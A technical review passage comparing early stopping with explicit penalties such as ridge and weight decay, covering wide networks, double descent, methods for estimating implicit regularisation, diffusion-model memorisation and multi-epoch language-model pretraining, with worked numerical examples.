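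In all six cases the individual weights followed similar curves on the two paths. The lowest prediction errors at the training inputs were also close, and neither method was consistently better. The experiments compare both paths and risks, but only in plots, without measured distances. The Poisson case goes slightly beyond the theory, because the Poisson loss is not smooth. Gradient descent needed 2.3 million small steps in the larger Poisson problem.

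Paik and colleagues matched each training time $t$ with two penalties, $\lambda=1/(2t)$ and $\lambda=2/t$ in the notation used here, which are the two ends of their envelope. Gradient descent was closer to the solution with the weaker penalty, $\lambda=1/(2t)$, in both penalised training error and risk. The spectral filters explain this for linear regression, although Paik and colleagues describe the correspondence as stronger than existing theory predicts.

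In the smaller linear problem, the noise variance is 25 and the eigenvalues cluster around 1. The best ridge penalty is then 0.375, which keeps 73% of the fit in a typical direction. Gradient flow keeps 73% at $t=1.30$, so the matching penalty is $0.49/t$. In the larger problem, the average nonzero eigenvalue is 2, the best penalty is 0.75, and gradient flow reaches the same fit at $t=0.65$, which again gives $0.49/t$. The rule $\lambda=1/t$ describes the start of training, but by the time both methods reach their lowest risk, the matching penalty is about half as large.

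Independent features are a favourable case for path similarity. With 200 examples and 20 features, the largest eigenvalue is only about four times the smallest, so the two filters cannot differ much. Strongly correlated features would be a harder test.

Paik and colleagues also compared exponentiated gradient descent with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, for averages of 20 and 60 models. The risk curves were again similar, but here they matched most closely at $\lambda=1/t$. Both paths ended at sparse averages.

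### From linear models to wide networks

A neural network's predictions $f(x;\theta)$ are not linear in its weights $\theta$, but they are nearly linear over short distances. Near the starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start of training and whose weights are the changes $\theta-\theta_0$. In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights can together change the predictions substantially. The gradients therefore stay almost constant, and the approximation holds throughout training. The inner products of these gradients define the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018.

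In this kernel regime, the exact formulas for least squares apply with the untrained network's errors as the labels and $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, the squared distance from the starting weights, as the matching penalty. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero, so it is a different penalty unless training starts at zero.

Most practical networks learn features, meaning that the gradients change during training, and then these formulas no longer apply.

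The first theorems on early-stopped networks covered training in which the weights stay close to their starting point. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved in 2019 that, for clustered inputs with a limited share of wrong labels, a wide network fits the correct labels first and must move far from its starting weights to fit the wrong ones. In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021), Ji, Li and Telgarsky proved that shallow networks trained with logistic loss can approach the best possible risk on noisy data if training stops at the right time. Both results concern risk and do not compare stopping with a penalty.

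### Test error that falls twice

Early stopping usually relies on the assumption that test error falls and then rises during training. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) found that the test error of large image classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels could fall, rise and then fall again, so stopping at the first rise would miss the second fall.

This pattern does not require feature learning, because the bias and variance formula for gradient flow already allows it. Suppose the inputs have three groups of directions:

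- A strong group has eigenvalue 1 and contains signal with variance 1.
- A middle group has eigenvalue 0.1 and contains no signal, but has enough directions to add 0.5 to the error once the model has fitted their noise.
- A weak group has eigenvalue 0.001 and contains signal with variance 0.5.

If the noise in the first and last groups is negligible, the prediction error starts at 1.5 and falls to 0.53 at $t=2.5$, when the model has learned the strong signal. It rises to 0.95 at $t=50$ as the model fits the noise in the middle group, then falls to 0.51 by $t=2{,}000$ as the model learns the weak signal. With the same numbers, ridge's error falls to 0.58, rises to 0.83 and ends at 0.50 as its penalty shrinks. A second descent is therefore not evidence that the two paths have separated.

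### Estimating the penalty of a trained network

For least squares, early stopping is exactly equivalent to a generalised ridge penalty. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate such a penalty for any trained model, even when no formula for the penalty is known.

Their method assumes that the trained weights $w$ minimise $f(w)+R(w;\Lambda)$, where $f$ is the training error and $R$ is a penalty with unknown coefficients $\Lambda$. At a minimum the two gradients cancel, so $\nabla R=-\nabla f$. The training data determine $\nabla f$, and the method chooses the $\Lambda$ that comes closest to satisfying this equation. It measures the fit by the share of the squared length of $\nabla f$ that the penalty accounts for. For a plain ridge penalty, this share is the squared cosine of the angle between $w$ and $-\nabla f$.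 In Friedman and Popescu's two-input example, the share is 99.5% for gradient flow at $t=1$.

To test the method on known penalties, Rudoler and colleagues first trained deep ReLU networks with 36 combinations of $\ell_1$ and squared-norm penalties, each on ten datasets. The method accurately estimated penalties of moderate strength. Very weak penalties affected the gradient too little to be estimated well, and very strong ones drove many weights so close to zero that the two kinds of penalty became hard to distinguish.

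One experiment tested early stopping on linear regression with 1,000 examples and ten features, stopping gradient descent at step 500. The theoretical penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 independent entries, but one stopped model supplies only ten equations. The experiment therefore combined models trained on ten datasets and recovered the matrix. At least ten models are needed, because nine leave one entry undetermined. The exact penalty differs between datasets if their inputs differ, so a single estimated matrix can only be a compromise. With 1,000 examples and ten independent features, these differences should be small.

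In a second test they used a single stopped model and a diagonal penalty, with one coefficient for each of the ten weights. Training to convergence with this penalty gave exactly the early-stopped weights. This test is much weaker than it appears, because ten coefficients can satisfy ten equations for almost any weights. In Friedman and Popescu's example, neither gradient flow nor ridge reaches the weights $(0.5,\,1.5)$, but a diagonal penalty with coefficients 2.1 and 0.57 makes them the unique minimiser, so they would pass this test too.

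A third test fitted a single ridge coefficient at each training step. The coefficient fell towards zero, closely following the theory. This result and the recovered matrix support the exact formula for least squares. Both results concern penalties and weights, not risks. Rudoler and colleagues did not test early stopping in a deep network.

Their experiment on dropout suggests how such a test could fail. Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training, and for linear models it acts like an adaptive squared-norm (ridge) penalty. In networks trained on handwritten digits, a ridge penalty explained only a small share of the gradient. Retraining with the estimated penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance.

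### Penalising the length of the path

In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) ask which penalty should replace $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ when features change during training. In the kernel regime, gradient flow reaches the same solution as training with this penalty in the limit where the penalty's strength goes to zero. Whittle and colleagues prove that the two solutions generally differ in the feature-learning regime, because the training path curves while the penalty measures straight-line distance from $\theta_0$.

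The simplest example is the model $f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2x$ with one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$. From the starting point $(2,0)$, gradient flow ends at $(2.058,\,0.486)$. A vanishing penalty on distance from the starting point selects the nearest interpolator, $(2.107,\,0.475)$, and vanishing weight decay selects $(1,1)$. From $(0.5,\,0.5)$ all three end at $(1,1)$, so the solutions usually differ, but not always. The difference doesn't affect accuracy here, since every interpolator gives the same function, $f(x)=x$. In larger networks, different interpolators can make different predictions on new inputs.

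As a replacement, they propose the squared length of the training path, which they call arc ridge. Let

$$s(t)=\int_0^t\|\dot\theta(u)\|\,du$$

be the distance travelled so far, and add $\lambda s^2$ to the training error $f$. Under gradient flow the path moves in the direction $-\nabla f$, so extending it slightly lowers $f$ and raises $s$. Treating the path so far as fixed, the gradient of the penalised objective is

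$$\Big(1-\frac{2\lambda s}{\|\nabla f\|}\Big)\nabla f .$$

The penalty changes the speed of training but not its direction. The weights follow the original path and stop where

$$2\lambda s=\|\nabla f\| .$$

The claimed equivalence with early stopping requires exact gradient flow, a loss that is strictly convex in the predictions, and more weights than training examples. The matrix of prediction gradients must also have singular values between two positive constants near the interpolators and along the whole path. Whittle and colleagues checked this last condition on 16 training points, using networks with hidden layers of 64 to 16,384 units, and found that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel stayed away from zero. Their proposition states that the stopping point is unique, but their proof establishes only that one exists. If the gradient grows again later in training, several points may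 satisfy the equation, and training halts at the first.

The equivalence is almost a definition. The arc ridge penalty depends on the whole optimisation path, not just the final weights, so arc ridge is a stopping rule written as a penalty. The equivalence does not compare that path with the solutions of a separate problem or show that the stopping point has low risk.

Whittle and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$, which requires an estimate of the noise but no validation data. However, the best value also depends on the size of the true weights, as the hand-worked example from the first section shows. The path there is straight, and the rule stops when the model has fitted a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the labels, exactly as ridge does. With $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the suggested value makes the rule stop at 99% of the fit, where the error on fresh labels is 1.98, compared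 with 1.75 at the best value, $\lambda=1/3$.

The neural-network experiments tested the penalties by fine-tuning pretrained networks. A ResNet18 image model learned to predict age from photographs, with three random seeds, and a DistilBERT language model learned to predict scores from Yelp reviews, with two seeds. Every penalised run also used early stopping on validation data. Weight decay, the distance penalty and arc ridge had similar test errors when the penalty was weak. When it was strong, the error rose sharply for weight decay and the distance penalty but only mildly for arc ridge.

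The final test errors suggest that arc ridge is safer when the penalty is too strong, but not that its best setting is more accurate. Numerical problems may partly explain the sharp rise in error for the distance penalty and the large gap between the two methods at high strengths. As either penalty grows without limit, it should leave the weights at their starting values, so both methods should give the same error. Whittle and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate at the highest strength because training was unstable. The runs used momentum and small batches of data, which the equivalence theorem does not cover.

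### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. During training, a network learns the score from real images with added noise. The score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. If the network minimises its training loss exactly, it learns the score of the noised training set. Following that score down to low noise levels reproduces the training images, so a network that fits perfectly has memorised them.

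*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) proves that no network can closely match both the training score and the true score at low noise levels unless the training set is very large. The required number of examples grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data. With the constants stated in the theorem, however, the bound is too weak to constrain typical image models. For images with 3,072 values, like those in CIFAR-10, it exceeds one example only if the noising time is below about $2.5\times10^{-6}$, whereas common implementations stop at $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-5}$.

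A linear version of the problem explains why full training does harm and why stopping early helps. Suppose the data have $d$ independent coordinates of variance 1 and there are $d/10$ training examples. Noising shrinks the data slightly, so each noisy coordinate still has variance 1, of which 0.18 is noise. The true score is $-x$. In the 90% of directions that contain no training data, the noise is the only source of variance during training, so full training leads to a score of $-x/0.18$, which is about 5.6 times too large. In regression, by contrast, the minimum-norm interpolator has zero weight in such directions.

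Gradient flow from zero reaches the correct value in these directions on its way to the wrong one. On half the loss, its coefficient at time $t$ is

$$\frac{1-e^{-0.18t}}{0.18},$$

which equals 1 at $t\approx1.1$. By then the other directions have already converged. The mean squared error of the score per coordinate is 1 at the start, about 0.08 at $t=1.1$, and about 18 after full training. The model thus generalises before it memorises, even though it is linear.

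Farghly and colleagues trained image-generating networks of different sizes to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. The test error fell and then rose as the networks grew. The smallest networks produced poor images, medium-sized ones generalised, and the largest reproduced training images. These results are final scores at different model sizes, so they show the danger of training to convergence but do not identify the best stopping time.

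*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) found that the training time needed to generate good images did not depend on the number of training examples, while the time at which memorisation began grew in proportion to that number. More data therefore give a longer period in which stopping is safe. The study measured sample quality and memorisation during training, but did not make a matching comparison of penalties. Both studies support early stopping where benign overfitting fails, and neither shows the flat risk that theory predicts for some regression problems.

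### Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Developers usually train language models on most of their text only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit. When text is scarce, they can make several passes, or epochs, over the same data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

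Their baseline used the customary weight decay of 0.1, with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each model size. The best validation loss was 3.75 nats per token. They then tuned the weight decay as well:

| Parameters | 150M | 300M | 600M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Best weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The loss fell to 3.57 for the 300-million-parameter model, and the fitted curve gives about 3.47 for the largest model and extrapolates to 3.43 at unlimited size. Larger models needed both a stronger penalty and less training. With the stronger penalty, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, as regression theory predicts for a well-tuned ridge penalty, but without it the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million.

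In this comparison, tuned weight decay was added to a tuned number of epochs, and the baseline already had some decay, so the experiment does not test early stopping against a penalty. Each number of epochs was also a separate run whose learning rate fell to zero at the end, so the runs are not points on a single optimisation path. The final losses show that choosing the training length does not make a penalty unnecessary.

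The size of the gain is consistent with least-squares theory. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would approach about 1.9 with unlimited data. The excess loss above that limit is about 1.85 without the tuned penalty and 1.57 with it, a ratio of 1.18. Under a spherical prior, the best early-stopped linear model can have up to 1.21 times the excess risk of the best ridge model. This theorem does not cover language models, and the limit is an extrapolation, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

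A stronger penalty did not always help. Weight decay gave no benefit when Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on four billion tokens of mathematical text. This fits Whittle and colleagues' argument that shrinking pretrained weights towards zero can destroy useful features, although Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, tracked validation loss during training on 10 to 100 million tokens. At a fixed model size, validation loss reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum earlier. These curves show the risk along the optimisation path, but the study's main comparison is with ensembles and larger models, not with penalties.

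The narrow range of epochs has a parallel in the linear theory. If the best number of epochs is constant and the batch size is fixed, the best number of steps grows in proportion to the amount of data. Under the power-law assumptions used earlier, this happens when $r=(a-1)/(2a)$, the borderline below which a single pass becomes too short. Yang and colleagues did not measure $a$ or $r$ for their models, so the narrow range is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

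Averaging several models allows longer training. An ensemble of four models, which averages their outputs before converting them to probabilities, had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width at the same training cost. Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model on random features. For $E$ models trained on the same data, the expected test error at time $t$ is

$$C_{\text{cross}}(t)+\frac{C_{\text{self}}(t)-C_{\text{cross}}(t)}{E},$$

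where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the expected product of two models' errors. Averaging reduces only the second term, the part of the error that differs between models.

When the number of features equals the number of examples and the labels have no noise, $C_{\text{self}}$ eventually grows like $\sqrt t$. Ordinary linear regression with noisy labels and $p=n$ shows why a square root appears. There, the density of eigenvalues $s$ near zero is proportional to $s^{-1/2}$, and integrating the variance $(1-e^{-ts})^2/s$ over that density gives a result proportional to $\sqrt t$.

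Meanwhile, $C_{\text{cross}}$ approaches a limit. If the true weights are smaller in weaker directions, the remaining gap shrinks like $J/\sqrt t$ for some $J>0$. Minimising

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt t}+\frac{H\sqrt t}{E}$$

gives a best stopping time of $t=JE/H$, where $H$ is the constant in the growth of $C_{\text{self}}$. For large ensembles, four times as many models therefore justify four times as much training. If the true weights have equal size in every direction, the gap shrinks like $1/t$ and the best time grows like $E^{2/3}$, or 2.5 times for four times as many models. If the true weights are larger in weaker directions, the best time stays bounded.

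Kim and colleagues' results agree with the direction of this prediction. Their large ensembles did best when each member trained for more epochs with less weight decay than the best single model, and the excess loss fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of members. The exact powers of $E$ are untested in language models, and they hold only when the numbers of features and examples are equal. With any other fixed ratio, the error in Yang and colleagues' model stops growing.
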